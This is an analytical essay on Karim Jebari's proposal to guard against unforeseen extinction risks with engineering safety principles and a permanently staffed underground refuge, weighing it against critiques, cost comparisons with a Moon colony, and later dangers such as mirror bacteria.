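# Karim Jebari's robust strategy for reducing existential risk

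## The argument for guarding against unforeseen causes of extinction

Karim Jebari's *Existential Risks* is a philosophical paper about protecting humanity from causes of extinction that nobody has foreseen. Jebari wrote it at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, and the journal Science and Engineering Ethics published it online in 2014 and in print in 2015. He proposes borrowing the rules of thumb that engineers use to limit the harm from failures they cannot predict, an approach he calls engineering safety. His worked example is an underground refuge with people living in it at all times.

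Jebari argues that most attempts to reduce the risk of extinction deal with particular dangers, such as nuclear war or pandemics. He thinks psychology partly explains this, since people tend to treat the worst disaster in history as the worst that can happen, even though that disaster was itself unprecedented when it happened. To his knowledge, nobody had proposed an explicit approach to unforeseen dangers. This claim to novelty is fairly narrow, because earlier writers had discussed shelters, food stockpiles and space colonies, all of which might also help against unforeseen dangers. Jebari adds a reason for choosing measures on that basis. *Democratising Risk*, a later critique, makes a similar complaint about the field, listing "simplistic, threat-based models of risk assessment" among its methodological limitations.

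An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of the ability to create or sustain value. Jebari uses the wider term "global catastrophe" for any event that kills at least 10 million people on at least two continents. He takes the term "black swan" from the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who uses it for a rare, high-impact event beyond normal expectations. A black swan extinction event is a possible cause of extinction that is unknown until it happens.

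Jebari's argument depends largely on how bad extinction would be. On a common-sense view, it is as bad as one premature death multiplied by the number of people alive at the time. The philosopher Derek Parfit objected that this leaves out everyone who would have lived later. Jebari also follows the astronomer Carl Sagan, who saw a vast difference between killing 99 percent of humanity and killing all of it, because trillions of people may be still to come if the species lasts some 10 million years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom puts the loss at the combined value of all the lives that extinction would prevent. Not every moral theory adds up lives in this way, and Jebari admits that population ethics is full of paradoxes. He answers that people who are unsure which theory is right should give the adding-up theories at least some probability, and that the case for preventing extinction seems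 overwhelming if one of those theories is true. This argument weighs moral theories by their probability, which is close to the method he sets aside for unknown dangers.

### The premises

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some of the ways in which humanity could die out are unknown today.
2. Decision theory that starts from a fixed list of outcomes cannot deal with them properly, and neither can probabilistic risk analysis, which estimates how likely each kind of failure is.
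3. Engineers who build complex systems face the same difficulty, and they have rules that limit harm even when nobody knows what will go wrong.
4. Humanity should therefore apply those rules to the risk of extinction.

Some causes of extinction are almost certainly unknown, just as nobody in 1850 could have listed thermonuclear war. It is less clear how much of the total risk they make up. Jebari relies on Taleb's claim that black swans become more common and more damaging as the world grows more interconnected and technology speeds up, but offers no data of his own.

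The case against probabilistic methods rests on the distinction between risk and uncertainty, which Jebari's Stockholm colleague Sven Ove Hansson (2006) explains with everyday examples in *Safe Design*. Roulette players decide under risk because they know the probabilities, while someone choosing between two dinner parties decides under uncertainty, without knowing them. Uncertainty also covers cases where even the possible outcomes are unknown. An engineer may know from experience how often a component fails, but she has no such record for a new type of failure, and she can hardly correct a calculation for the possibility that the calculation itself is wrong.

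A defender of ordinary decision theory can reply that people can add "something else" to the list of outcomes and give it a number. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) cites two versions of this reply. Richard Bradley argues that the standard rules for probabilities need only trivial changes to allow for possibilities we have failed to think of. John Broome, writing on climate policy, advises people to make their best guesses and stick with expected value. So "cannot" in the second premise looks too strong. People can assign the number, but they have very little evidence to base it on, and a plan that does best on one guess may do terribly on another that fits the evidence equally well. The argument probably needs only this weaker premise.

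Jebari lists the usual sources of failure in complex engineered systems as unforeseen circumstances, poor theoretical understanding, higher loads than expected, and human error. Each has a plausible counterpart among causes of extinction. For example, an attempt to cool the planet could go wrong because scientists misunderstand the climate, or a nuclear war could coincide with unusual volcanic activity. The analogy is weaker in one respect, because engineers have been able to improve their codes of practice after losing many bridges and boilers, while humanity has no extinctions of its own to learn from. The comparison may therefore support having a margin of safety, but it doesn't help much in deciding how large the margin should be.

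### Safety factors and safety barriers

In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) collected 24 principles from the engineering literature and sorted them into four groups: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail (systems that fail in a less harmful way) and procedural safeguards. Jebari picks out two principles as well suited to guarding against extinction.

A safety factor is the ratio between the load a system can bear and the load it is allowed to carry. If calculations show that a bridge can support 100 tons, the operator might limit traffic to 50 tons, a safety factor of 2, or to 10 tons, a safety factor of 10. The margin helps if the steel is weaker than expected or the theory behind the calculation is inaccurate. Hansson also supports safety factors on statistical grounds, because test data often fit several probability distributions about equally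 well in the middle range, while those distributions differ greatly at the extremes, where failures occur.

Jebari treats humanity's numbers and geographical spread as its safety margin. With eight billion people alive, a disaster that killed 99.99 percent of them would leave 800,000. He also includes diversity, and uses livestock to show why it matters. Farmers do well by all keeping the same kind of fast-growing animals, until a new pathogen kills them. He warns against building up diversity with a single threat in mind, since a population with varied immune systems could still be alike in some other way that turns out to matter.

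This argument has a limit that Jebari does not discuss. He values safety factors because they do not depend on knowing the source of failure, but Hansson notes that a factor typically protects against one particular mechanism. A structure may need one factor against bending out of shape and another against metal fatigue. Likewise, a large population protects against causes that kill a share of people or strike only some regions, but it does little against a cause that reaches everybody. A society also cannot increase every kind of diversity at once, so it must still judge which dangers are more likely when choosing among them.

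A safety barrier is one of several independent defences, each meant to stop a failure or limit its damage on its own. In Jebari's example of a medieval fortress, attackers had to cross a moat and climb high walls while soldiers poured boiling oil on them, and if they got in, the nobility might still escape through a secret passage. A modern example is a nuclear reactor that shuts down passively in an emergency, without operator action. The barriers should also differ, so that whatever breaches one does not automatically breach the next.

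Hansson starts with the Titanic, whose builders trusted its watertight compartments and gave it lifeboats for only about half the people on board. He then imagines a new ship for which analysts calculate an extremely low chance of sinking and a cost of over $1 billion for each life that lifeboats would save. He argues that a good engineer should install the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong and a sinking without lifeboats would be disastrous. This is perhaps the clearest statement of the intuition behind Jebari's proposal.

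How much protection several barriers give together depends heavily on whether they fail independently, as some invented figures show. Suppose that three barriers each fail 1 time in 10. If they fail independently, all three fail together 1 time in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose that half of each barrier's failures come from a shared cause, which occurs 5 percent of the time and defeats all three at once. The chance of total failure is then about 1 in 20, fifty times higher, though each barrier on its own is as reliable as before. Adding a fourth barrier of the same kind would lower the chance of total failure to 1 in 10,000 if the failures were independent, but would leave it at about 1 in 20 if they had the shared cause.

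Engineers can look for known causes that would make several safeguards fail together, such as a power supply that feeds every pump. Nobody can check in advance which defences a black swan extinction event would defeat together. Jebari sensibly recommends making the barriers as different from one another as possible, but this does not guarantee that their combined failure rate is close to what it would be if they failed independently.

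### Robust decision making and info-gap

Jebari compares his approach with two methods for making decisions under deep uncertainty, when nobody can reliably list the possible outcomes or estimate their probabilities. Both methods favour a robust strategy, which limits harm across many possible futures, over one that does best in the expected future.

Robust decision making comes from RAND, an American research institute. Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out the procedure there in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts build a computer model and run it hundreds to millions of times, each time combining one strategy with one guess about how the world works. The computer then searches for futures in which a promising strategy fails, people revise the strategy, and the search starts again. Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early application to climate policy, in which researchers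 compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for clean technology and a mixture of the two. They represented uncertainty by 1,611 combinations of assumptions and scored each policy by its regret, the gap between its result and the best policy's result in the same future. The mixture did better than the tax alone under certain conditions, for example when people differed in their preferences and could learn about a technology by adopting it.

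A model can vary only what its builders put into it. Lempert and colleagues hope that a sufficiently diverse collection of simulated futures will include one close enough to what actually happens. This hope has some basis in the case of extinction, because very different causes might have similar effects. An asteroid and a nuclear war could both ruin harvests, for example, and a planner can prepare for ruined harvests without knowing which is coming. But the model still leaves out causes whose effects nobody has imagined.

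Ben-Haim (2010), an engineer at the Technion in Israel who developed info-gap, explains that his method begins with a best estimate and asks how wrong it can be before a plan stops giving acceptable results. In symbols, let ũ be the estimate and U(α, ũ) the set of possibilities within distance α of it. Let R(q, u) be the result of decision q if the truth is u, and let r be the lowest acceptable result. Then:

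robustness of q = the largest α for which R(q, u) ≥ r for every u in U(α, ũ)

Suppose a town expects a famine to last two years. Food for five years would still be enough if the famine lasted three years longer than expected, while food for three years would cover only one extra year, so info-gap ranks the larger stock higher. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) call this robust satisficing, which means deciding what outcome is good enough and then choosing the option that delivers it under the widest set of circumstances.

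In *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (2007), the mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objects that info-gap searches only the neighbourhood of the starting estimate. Under severe uncertainty the estimate is assumed to be poor, so the true value may be far from it. His example is an investor who divides a sum between two assets and needs a return of at least 10. If the estimated values are 16 and 14, info-gap puts three fifths of the money in the first asset. If they are 20 and 20, it divides the money equally. The investor has no good grounds for preferring one estimate to the other, yet the advice depends on which is used. Sniedovich also proves that extending the full range of possibilities further beyond the region searched does not change the answer.

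Ben-Haim replies that the analysis is not local, since the sets usually expand without limit as α grows, and that nobody has to believe the estimate. But he accepts that changing the estimate will usually change the decision, which seems to leave the main objection standing. The problem is worse for black swan extinction events, because there may be no estimate to start from when nobody has thought of the cause. Jebari's argument survives the criticism because he does not use info-gap to derive anything, but the resemblance to info-gap gives his argument little support. Safety factors share some of the weakness, since the engineer multiplies a calculated load, while barriers share less of it.

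Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether robustness is a sound norm for long-term policy, using robust decision making as their case. They see no track record to support it, because the long-run results of such policies have not arrived yet. They also suspect that the approach relies on probabilities without acknowledging it. Calling a strategy robust means claiming that it does well in more futures than its rivals, and "more" requires some way of measuring sets of futures. Because exactly one of those futures will come true, the measure behaves much like a probability distribution that treats them all as equally likely. Jebari is open to this objection when he writes that refuges would help in a wide range of known and unknown scenarios, because the width of that range depends on how scenarios are counted. A pandemic, for example, can count as one scenario, or as a hundred if each strain is counted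 separately.

The norm suits extinction well in one respect. Mogensen and Thorstad argue that a satisfactory result should be one that clears a fixed threshold, and survival is about as clear a threshold as there could be. They think a fixed threshold fits catastrophes better than regret does, since a runaway greenhouse effect would still be a catastrophe if every available policy led to it. They also mention the idea that options which do acceptably in all the scenarios people can think of are more likely to avoid catastrophe in the ones they can't. This would give Jebari most of what he needs, but Mogensen and Thorstad are not sure they endorse it, and they leave open whether the norm is sound.

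### Cost-effectiveness without probabilities

Jebari argues that refuges would be prudent, but he also appeals to the cost-effectiveness of substantially reducing an existential risk and concludes that a refuge may give "much more risk reduction for the money invested" than a colony on the Moon. Both claims require an estimate of how much risk a refuge removes. This is roughly p × s, where p is the probability of a catastrophe that would otherwise kill everyone and s is the probability that enough people survive it in the refuge. Jebari estimates costs but gives no value for p or s. The one extinction probability he cites, a 19 percent chance over the next century from a 2008 survey of experts, does not separate unknown causes from known ones.

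Part of the claim does not depend on p. If a refuge and a Moon colony protected equally well against the same catastrophes, p and s would cancel out and the cheaper project would be the better choice. Jebari says that refuges could offer similar benefits, but grants that they lack the benefit of distance. The comparison therefore depends on what share of the unknown catastrophes would strike the whole Earth, including underground, which is again a question of probability.

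Another defence, based on Hansson's lifeboats, is to build the refuge whatever the calculations show. This gives up the claim to cost-effectiveness and makes it hard to explain why one refuge is enough and ten are not. Appealing to the enormous value of the future does not solve the problem, because if any positive p × s justifies the expense, it also justifies the Moon colony that Jebari considers too expensive for now.

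Ben-Haim shows that, under particular conditions, any change that makes a plan more robust also makes it more likely to succeed, even when nobody knows its probability of success. Such a result could justify preferring one refuge design to another, but it could not show that either is worth the money, because both might be very unlikely to succeed.

The most promising repair is probably to ask how different the numbers would have to be to change the conclusion, as Lempert and colleagues recommend for any analysis that uses probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government would pay 100 billion dollars to remove one percentage point of extinction risk, and that a refuge costs 10 billion. The refuge is worth building if p × s is at least 1 in 1,000. If it would work 1 time in 10, then p must be at least 1 in 100. A government can apply this test without knowing p exactly, but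 it still has to judge whether p is above or below 1 in 100.

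## The proposed underground refuge: design and cost

Jebari calls his refuge a conceptual sketch, but he is fairly specific about who would live there, what they would eat and how they would decide to open the door. Although he intends the refuge as a safety barrier against unforeseen dangers, he justifies most of its features by citing known dangers.

### Site and residents

The refuge would stand far from cities and military bases, because these would be targets in a nuclear war and hostile groups might form in cities after a social collapse. It would be underground to protect against radiation, and builders could refit old mines, caves or disused shelters. Jebari also wants a region with few earthquakes and access to a confined aquifer, which is groundwater trapped beneath rock, in case something contaminates the surface water.

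People would live in the refuge at all times. Jebari proposes this because an engineered microbe could spread through the air and kill most of the people it infects. Carriers would soon become infectious but show no symptoms for a long time. By the time anyone raised the alarm, some of the people heading to a shelter would already be infected, whereas a refuge with healthy residents could keep its doors shut.

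Few people would agree to spend their lives underground, so Jebari would replace the residents about once a year, after a quarantine of at least a few weeks. These changeovers partly bring back the problem that permanent occupation was supposed to solve. Suppose a microbe spreads unnoticed for six months, and carriers stay well during a one-month quarantine. Any group that entered in the last five of those months could have brought it in, and with one changeover a year, the chance that it falls in that period is about 5 in 12. Two refuges that changed residents six months apart would largely fix this, since at most one of them could have a changeover in those five months. Jebari thinks rich and middle-income countries could each afford at least one refuge, but he doesn't discuss coordinating their rotations.

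Each refuge would hold about 150 people. This is Dunbar's number, an estimate by the anthropologist Robin Dunbar of how many stable relationships one person can maintain, with a range of 100 to 230. Residents would be aged 18 to 40 so that they could have children. Jebari advises against taking more women than men because an unequal ratio may increase competition for partners. Frozen embryos would add genetic variety. A small crew of engineers, doctors, psychologists and horticulturalists would run the refuge. The state would draft everyone else by lot, as American courts draft jurors, and pay them a little for lost income. It would screen out people who have strong antisocial tendencies or are likely to react badly to confinement. People who need specialist medical care could decline.

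Dunbar's number seems a weak basis for the size of a group that changes every year, since its members would hardly have time to form 150 stable relationships. It also has nothing to do with how many people humanity needs in order to recover. Jebari puts that figure at 80, roughly the number thought to have colonised the Americas.

The draft also conflicts with Jebari's wish to keep the location a state secret so that desperate or infected people cannot force their way in. A refuge that took in 150 new people a year would have had 4,500 residents over 30 years, in addition to its builders and suppliers. The state could try to transport residents without telling them where they were going, but it would be safer to assume that the location will become known and to rely on distance and strong doors.

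Jebari himself recognises another conflict. Survivors would need surface water, a mild climate and rich soil when they came out, but places with all three are rarely far from large populations. He leaves planners to weigh this up for each site.

### Living underground for decades

Some catastrophes could make the surface uninhabitable for many years, so Jebari wants provisions for at least a few decades. Stored food would not be enough, so residents would grow plants in water instead of soil and keep fish in tanks. Lamps and climate control for indoor farming use a lot of electricity. Jebari considers diesel generators impractical over such a period and proposes a small nuclear reactor, citing a Toshiba design intended to run for 30 years without refuelling.

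Jebari expects isolation to be a serious psychological hazard. His main example is Biosphere 2, a sealed complex in Arizona where eight people lived for two years in the early 1990s. They suffered depression, split into factions and stopped communicating properly. They were also short of food and oxygen, which Jebari thinks probably hurt morale, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the harm came from confinement alone. He also refers designers to research on polar stations and on Mars-500, a simulated Mars mission that kept its crew confined for 520 days. He recommends indoor gardens, regular exercise, plenty of space, and real work in maintenance, farming and medicine. Space would matter more over time because the residents would probably have children.

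Jebari treats the first years of rotation as an experiment in which staff could try different rules and see what prevents conflict and depression. He expects observations from the refuge itself to be a better guide than data from similar experiments. They would also account for a difference he does not mention, since participants in the earlier studies volunteered, whereas most of his residents would be there because their names were drawn. The plan seems sensible, but a year's stay with a known end date can provide only limited evidence about an indefinite one, and no drill can reproduce the belief that everyone outside is dead.

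This lack of evidence matters most for the rules on opening the door. Residents must be able to seal the refuge from inside, but those with relatives on the surface may want to leave too early. Jebari suggests either a temporary lock that closes at some sign of global catastrophe, perhaps a crash in world share prices, or a rule that the door opens only if a majority votes for it. He admits that nobody knows enough about how people behave in such situations to be confident in either. Share prices seem a poor trigger, because markets crash far more often than global catastrophes occur, and a microbe that nobody had noticed would not affect them.

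### Rebuilding, and other designs for refuges

The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed a similar refuge in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007). He imagines secret rooms deep in a mine, with supplies and a way to watch the surface and block the entrance. He assumes that humanity would need at least 100 survivors living close together to recover. Jebari objects that Hanson's refuges would not have permanent residents. This is a fair criticism of Hanson's idea of selling refuge tickets, with their price serving as a warning sign of disaster, because ticket holders would arrive late and might be infected. But Hanson's 2007 draft also suggests rotating people through the refuge and testing it with long trial stays, which is close to what Jebari recommends.

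Hanson also finds that a refuge would make little difference unless people vary widely in how vulnerable they are. If everyone is about equally vulnerable, a disaster will either leave a great many people alive or kill them all, so there is little point in preparing for cases in between. If vulnerability varies widely, some disasters could leave humanity just above or just below the minimum number of survivors it needs. In an example based on war deaths, the chance of ending up with fewer than n survivors is proportional to n^0.41, so halving that minimum would cut the risk from this kind of disaster by about 25 percent. This supports Jebari's proposal to store frozen embryos, since stored genes could make a smaller group viable. Hanson estimates that reducing the minimum from 1,000 people to 10 would be as good as making such disasters 50 times rarer, but his formula gives a factor of only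 about 7 (100^0.41 ≈ 6.6).

Jebari and Hanson disagree about what survivors should take with them. Jebari worries that earlier generations have used up the easily reached coal and oil, so he would supply solar cells, 3D printers, small factories that assemble themselves, practical manuals and an archive of science and culture. Hanson, writing earlier, argues that 100 people cannot support an industrial society and perhaps not even a farming one. He expects that their machines would soon break and that most of their books would describe skills they could not use. He would fill the refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers and the tools they know. He also doubts that depleted resources would matter much, and thinks humanity could return to its present level within 20,000 years.

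Hanson is probably right about the machines, because 150 people could not make replacement solar cells. If the aim is to avoid extinction, being able to grow food by hand matters more than returning quickly to industry. Few people drafted at random from a rich country could farm by hand, though Jebari's plan to teach gardening and mechanics during the stay would help a little.

Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, share many of Jebari's criteria, including permanent occupation, secrecy and self-sufficiency. They add that residents should be able to monitor the outside world, which would make the decision to open the door less risky. Their highest standard is surface-independence, or complete isolation from the Earth's surface, whether underground, under water or in space.

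This standard turns some of Jebari's assumptions into engineering problems. Stockpiled food could take up much of the refuge. Growing plants improves the air but may tie the refuge to the surface, while synthesizing food chemically uses less energy but may produce unpleasant meals. Baum and colleagues also point out that an underground refuge will overheat unless it can get rid of waste heat. Jebari does not discuss this, although his reactor would make it a large problem. A reactor that converts a third of its heat into electricity produces three megawatts of heat for every megawatt of electricity, and nearly all of that electricity turns back into heat when the residents use it. Baum and colleagues suggest networks of pipes in the surrounding rock, or a site near flowing groundwater or in ice. The refuge could also release heat at the surface, but a warm outlet would make a secret refuge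 easier to find.

### The cost comparison with a Moon colony

Jebari adopts the view of Jason Matheny and others that reducing extinction risk can be good value even at a high price. His own cost argument is mainly that a refuge would be far cheaper than a colony on the Moon. To estimate the cost of an 80-person colony, he takes the figures for a four-person base from *Costs of an International Lunar Base*, a 2009 estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and multiplies them by 20. For the refuge, he assumes that the reactor would be the most expensive item and uses the cost of an Ohio-class nuclear submarine as a guide, then allows for the refuge costing ten times as much.

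| Project | People | Construction (US$) | Running costs per year (US$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon base, CSIS estimate | 4 | 35 billion | 7.35 billion |
| Moon colony, scaled up by Jebari | 80 | 700 billion | about 150 billion |
| Ohio-class submarine | 155 | 2 billion | not given |
| Refuge, if ten times dearer | about 150 | 20 billion | not given |

Jebari thinks the colony could easily cost two or three times as much as this, since the Apollo programme alone cost 170 billion in 2005 dollars. But scaling everything by headcount inflates the figure, because CSIS includes 14 billion dollars for developing two landers, which a space programme would pay only once. If only the base modules and their launches grow with the population, the total is about 400 billion dollars. However, CSIS leaves out the cost of developing the heavy rocket and the crew capsule, and notes that NASA projects have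 typically run 50 percent over budget.

The bigger problem is that the CSIS base would depend on Earth for all its supplies. About half of its running costs are for 15 cargo flights a year, and a colony of 80 would need 300 flights. Jebari's figure of 150 billion a year therefore covers a colony that would die out soon after the flights stopped. He says that self-sufficiency would require industry on the Moon at a further, uncertain cost, so the price of a lunar refuge that could survive without Earth is unknown.

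His figure for the underground refuge is also rough, because a submarine carries food for a few months and depends on dockyards for maintenance, whereas the refuge would have to operate for decades without outside food or maintenance. In *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, Turchin and Green propose using military nuclear submarines, or vessels derived from them, as refuges. They consider this very cost-effective.

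Jebari gives no running costs for his refuge, though it would have to pay staff, guards and residents and maintain its reactor. If this cost a tenth of the construction price each year (an invented figure), it would add 60 billion dollars over 30 years to the original 20 billion. A government would then be committing itself to 80 billion dollars, which is still much less than the colony would cost.

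Jebari does not estimate how much risk either project would remove, but ranking them requires less information. By his construction figures, the colony costs 35 times as much as the refuge. Even if the colony saved humanity in every catastrophe that would otherwise kill everyone, the refuge would only have to work in more than 1 in 35 of them to remove more risk per dollar, or more than 1 in 20 if the colony costs $400 billion.

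### Settlement beyond Earth in 2026

Jebari expected space colonies to remain unfeasible for decades. He doubted that people could bear and raise healthy children in the Moon's low gravity. Mars has about a third of Earth's gravity, which may or may not be enough. Travelling there involves eight or nine months of radiation and weightlessness, followed by a difficult landing.

Governments have since become more ambitious about the Moon. According to Astronomy's *NASA’s $30B plan to build a Moon base* (2026), NASA intends to spend about $30 billion over a decade, deliver the first habitats between 2033 and 2036, and support four-person, 28-day missions. NASA's goal, according to its *Moon Base User’s Guide* (2026), is a continuous human presence, but the plans still include resupply with food, water, gases and spare parts.

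Baum and colleagues hoped to make space refuges affordable by adding them to missions that would happen anyway for scientific, political or commercial reasons. The NASA base could be such a mission, but CSIS's *Artemis and the Economics of a Permanent Moonbase* finds no significant non-government revenue from lunar activity so far and predicts little soon. It also notes that the United States cancelled two earlier attempts to return to the Moon because of their cost. Even a successful base would lack the industry and the children that a refuge needs, which may be the hardest things to add.

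Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, considers durable lunar outposts supplied from Earth plausible within 10 to 20 years, but expects broad local industry to take several decades. He considers a first human expedition to Mars within 10 to 20 years optimistic. Nobody yet knows whether people can carry pregnancies, grow up and have children of their own in partial gravity, and he concludes that no one can say when a population could survive without Earth. In his model of a settlement of 1,000 people, replacing and expanding equipment takes about 1.8 tonnes per resident each year. At that rate, Jebari's 80 colonists would need 144 tonnes a year, nearly as much as NASA plans to land in total from 2033 to 2036.

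Turyshev also shows how construction time reduces the benefit of a colony, since one that is finished after the catastrophe saves nobody. If f(t) is the probability density of a catastrophe that wipes out the population on Earth at time t, and q(t) is the chance that a colony would survive such an event at that time, then over a period T:

risk removed = ∫₀ᵀ f(t) q(t) dt

Suppose that the chance of such a catastrophe is 1 percent over the next century, spread evenly, and that a working colony would survive it 90 percent of the time. A colony that existed today would remove 0.90 percentage points of risk. One that took 30 years to become independent would protect humanity for only 70 of the 100 years and remove 0.63 points. Turyshev chose these numbers to illustrate the effect of delay, not as estimates.

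The same calculation favours Jebari's refuge, which he says could be ready at very short notice. If it took five years to build, it would need to work in only about two thirds of cases to match the colony's 0.63 points (0.95 × 0.66 ≈ 0.63).

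## Whether refuges would prevent extinction: objections and replies

Beckstead, who had commented on drafts of Jebari's 2014 paper, published a sceptical reply within months of its publication, *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015). He accepts much of the ethical case. He thinks a refuge would cost a great deal per life saved but might cost very little per future generation that gets to exist. However, he questions how often a refuge would make any difference.

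Beckstead describes a refuge as a bet on three things:

1. A global catastrophe occurs.
2. The people in the refuge survive it.
3. They then have advantages that let them help civilisation recover when people outside could not manage it alone.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. A refuge that survives a nuclear war unharmed has not prevented extinction if millions of people elsewhere also survive. Beckstead takes the catastrophes that other writers have proposed and asks which would meet the second and third conditions. He does not estimate how likely any of them is.

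| Kind of catastrophe | Examples | Beckstead's view of refuges |
|---|---|---|
| Too destructive | Alien invasion, runaway AI, self-replicating nanotechnology | The residents would die too |
| Not destructive enough | Earthquakes, hurricanes | Enough people would survive without one |
| Lasting environmental damage | Climate change, gamma-ray bursts, supernovae | Refuges do not address the problem |
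| Residents as sole survivors | Engineered pandemics, cobalt bombs | A compelling case if it happened, but very doubtful |
| Food crisis | Asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear winter | A hidden food store might help |
| Social collapse | Extreme pandemics or wars | Residents might be better organised than other survivors |

Hanson included earthquakes among the disasters that a refuge might guard against, assuming that the largest ones follow the same statistical pattern as smaller ones. Beckstead replies that rock breaks before it can store enough energy for a global catastrophe. The 1960 Chile earthquake was close to that limit and was still far from a global catastrophe.

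It is less clear whether refuges would help in a food crisis. A refuge would add almost nothing to the world's grain, livestock and fish, but it might stop people from sharing some of the food too thinly. Suppose that stocks could feed everybody for one year and harvests failed for five. If people shared the food equally, everyone would starve after a year, although the same food could keep a fifth of the population alive for all five. Food in a secret store would not be shared out equally or fought over. Beckstead points out that an armed group holding a few grain elevators might do the same, and that our ancestors lived through many huge volcanic eruptions without any stores.

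Beckstead considers only one catastrophe at a time, because combinations are very improbable if their causes are largely independent. This may leave out the most important cases. Participants in a 2022 workshop on shelters broadly agreed that few single causes could kill everyone, according to Janne Korhonen's report, *Sheltering humanity against x-risk*. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, expect some catastrophes to trigger others. Two independent catastrophes that each have a 1 in 100 chance of happening in a decade have a 1 in 10,000 chance of both happening. If the first raises the chance of the second to 1 in 5, the chance of both is 1 in 500. Combinations could make refuges more useful, because a second catastrophe could kill people outside who survived the first, but they could also last longer than a refuge's supplies.

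### Refuges that already exist

Beckstead also argues that humanity already has refuges of a kind. Switzerland has about 300,000 communal bunkers, with room for its whole population and food for four and a half months. The United States had 59 nuclear submarines in 2014, each typically carrying a crew of over 100 who could stay underwater for more than 90 days. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples live without modern technology, and Beckstead thinks a catastrophe that a refuge could withstand would be unlikely to kill all of them at once.

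Vaniver, who attended the 2022 workshop, makes a similar point about islands in the notes *Biodefense Shelters*. A ship reaches the Pitcairn Islands in the Pacific about once a year, so if a pandemic spread unnoticed for six months, the islanders would have roughly an even chance of hearing about it before the next ship arrived. Vaniver concludes that a new shelter would add to several existing refuges, and that most of the value comes from having the first.

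This is a strong objection to building a refuge against an ordinary pandemic, but existing refuges are poor substitutes in some other cases. Bunkers and private shelters generally hold no more than about a year's food. Submarine crews may not include enough women to repopulate the Earth. Isolated peoples could keep the species alive but might never rebuild an industrial civilisation. They also live in the open air, so they would be exposed if the air became dangerous.

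### Cobalt bombs

Jebari uses the cobalt bomb, the doomsday device in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, as his example of a catastrophe that would keep people underground for decades. The physicist Leó Szilárd described the bomb in 1950 and argued that it could cause human extinction. Its casing of ordinary cobalt would absorb neutrons from the explosion and turn into radioactive cobalt-60, which would come down as fallout. Jebari writes that any country able to make nuclear weapons could build one, and that it would leave an area lethal for about 60 years.

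Cobalt-60 loses half its radioactivity every 5.26 years, so about 1/2,700 of it remains after 60 years (about 11.4 half-lives). Jebari's figure of 60 years therefore implies that the fallout starts out about 2,700 times stronger than people could survive. If it started at 50 times the survivable level, people could return to the surface after about 30 years. That matches the life of his proposed reactor, so his refuge suits this weaker catastrophe better than the one he describes.

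Beckstead doubts that either version would happen. As far as is publicly known, nobody has built a cobalt bomb, and a British experiment with a radioactive tracer failed. A 1950 analysis by J. Arnold found it unlikely that the material would spread evenly enough to kill everyone. Even in Jebari's 60-year case, a place that received a hundredth of the average dose would become survivable after about 25 years, and a place that received less than 1/2,700 of it would never become lethal.

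If somebody managed to contaminate the whole Earth with a cobalt bomb, a purpose-built refuge would have a clear advantage. People in ordinary shelters would run out of food, and uncontacted peoples would have no protection. The cobalt bomb therefore illustrates what Jebari's refuge could do that existing refuges could not, but it gives little reason to expect that anyone will need one.

### Unknown dangers and mirror bacteria

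Jebari could accept all this and answer that he proposed the refuge mainly for dangers nobody has thought of. Beckstead cannot rule out an unforeseen catastrophe that only people in a refuge would survive, but he thinks it unlikely. Refuges seem unlikely to be what prevents extinction in any known catastrophe, so by default he expects the same of unknown ones. He also thinks his reasons for doubting refuges apply to unknown catastrophes, which will probably also be too destructive, not destructive enough, or harmful mainly through hunger and social collapse.

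This is a sensible default, but known dangers are the ones people found easiest to imagine, so they are not a random sample of all dangers. The induction also supports a low success rate better than a rate of zero. Engineered pandemics and cobalt bombs remain possible exceptions in a list of about 14 causes, though Beckstead doubts both. Turchin and Green reply in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* that even a one percent increase in the chance of survival is worth considering.

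Mirror bacteria, a danger that became widely known only in December 2024, are a test case. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known life is built from the same set of forms. Mirror bacteria would be built from the opposite set. Nobody has made any, but ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that leading biologists have called for a halt to research aimed at making them. The biologists argued that the bacteria would probably resist predators and get past the immune systems of people, animals and plants.

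Beckstead's list included engineered pandemics, so he partly foresaw this danger. But his main reason for expecting survivors was that somebody would have to make a special effort to infect isolated peoples. Bacteria that lived in soil and dust could reach them on the wind, which he mentions only briefly. Islanders, uncontacted peoples and the crews of surfaced submarines would all breathe the same air, and a shelter with filters might be one of the few places where anyone survived. So at least one danger that emerged after 2015 seems to fit the pattern that Beckstead expected unknown dangers not to fit. This is an inference from the biologists' warning that neither they nor Beckstead make.

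One case cannot show how often refuges would help. A fair test would count every danger that people have identified since 2015. Mirror bacteria might also belong in the category of lasting environmental damage. If they stayed in the soil and killed crops, the residents of a refuge would eventually run out of supplies and have nowhere to go.

Designers are already working on shelters for this danger. One design is an inflatable plastic room that people would set up inside a garage or warehouse. Fans keep the air pressure higher inside than outside, so any leak blows outwards, and incoming air passes through several filters in a row. Materials would cost about $10,000 per person, including a year's food but not labour, or $1.5 million for 150 people, compared with up to $20 billion for Jebari's refuge.

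The filters would have to be extremely good. Suppose that outdoor air contained 10 million microbes per cubic metre, as in the worst dust storms. If four people needed a total of 160 cubic metres of air a day, about 6 × 10¹¹ microbes would enter the filters each year. To keep the chance of even one getting through in a year below 1 percent, the filters could let through no more than about 1 in 10¹⁴. In tests at Los Alamos, filters in series let through about 1 particle of plutonium dust in 10¹² on average and 1 in 10¹⁰ at worst. A microbe would get in about every two years at the average rate and about every week at the worst rate.

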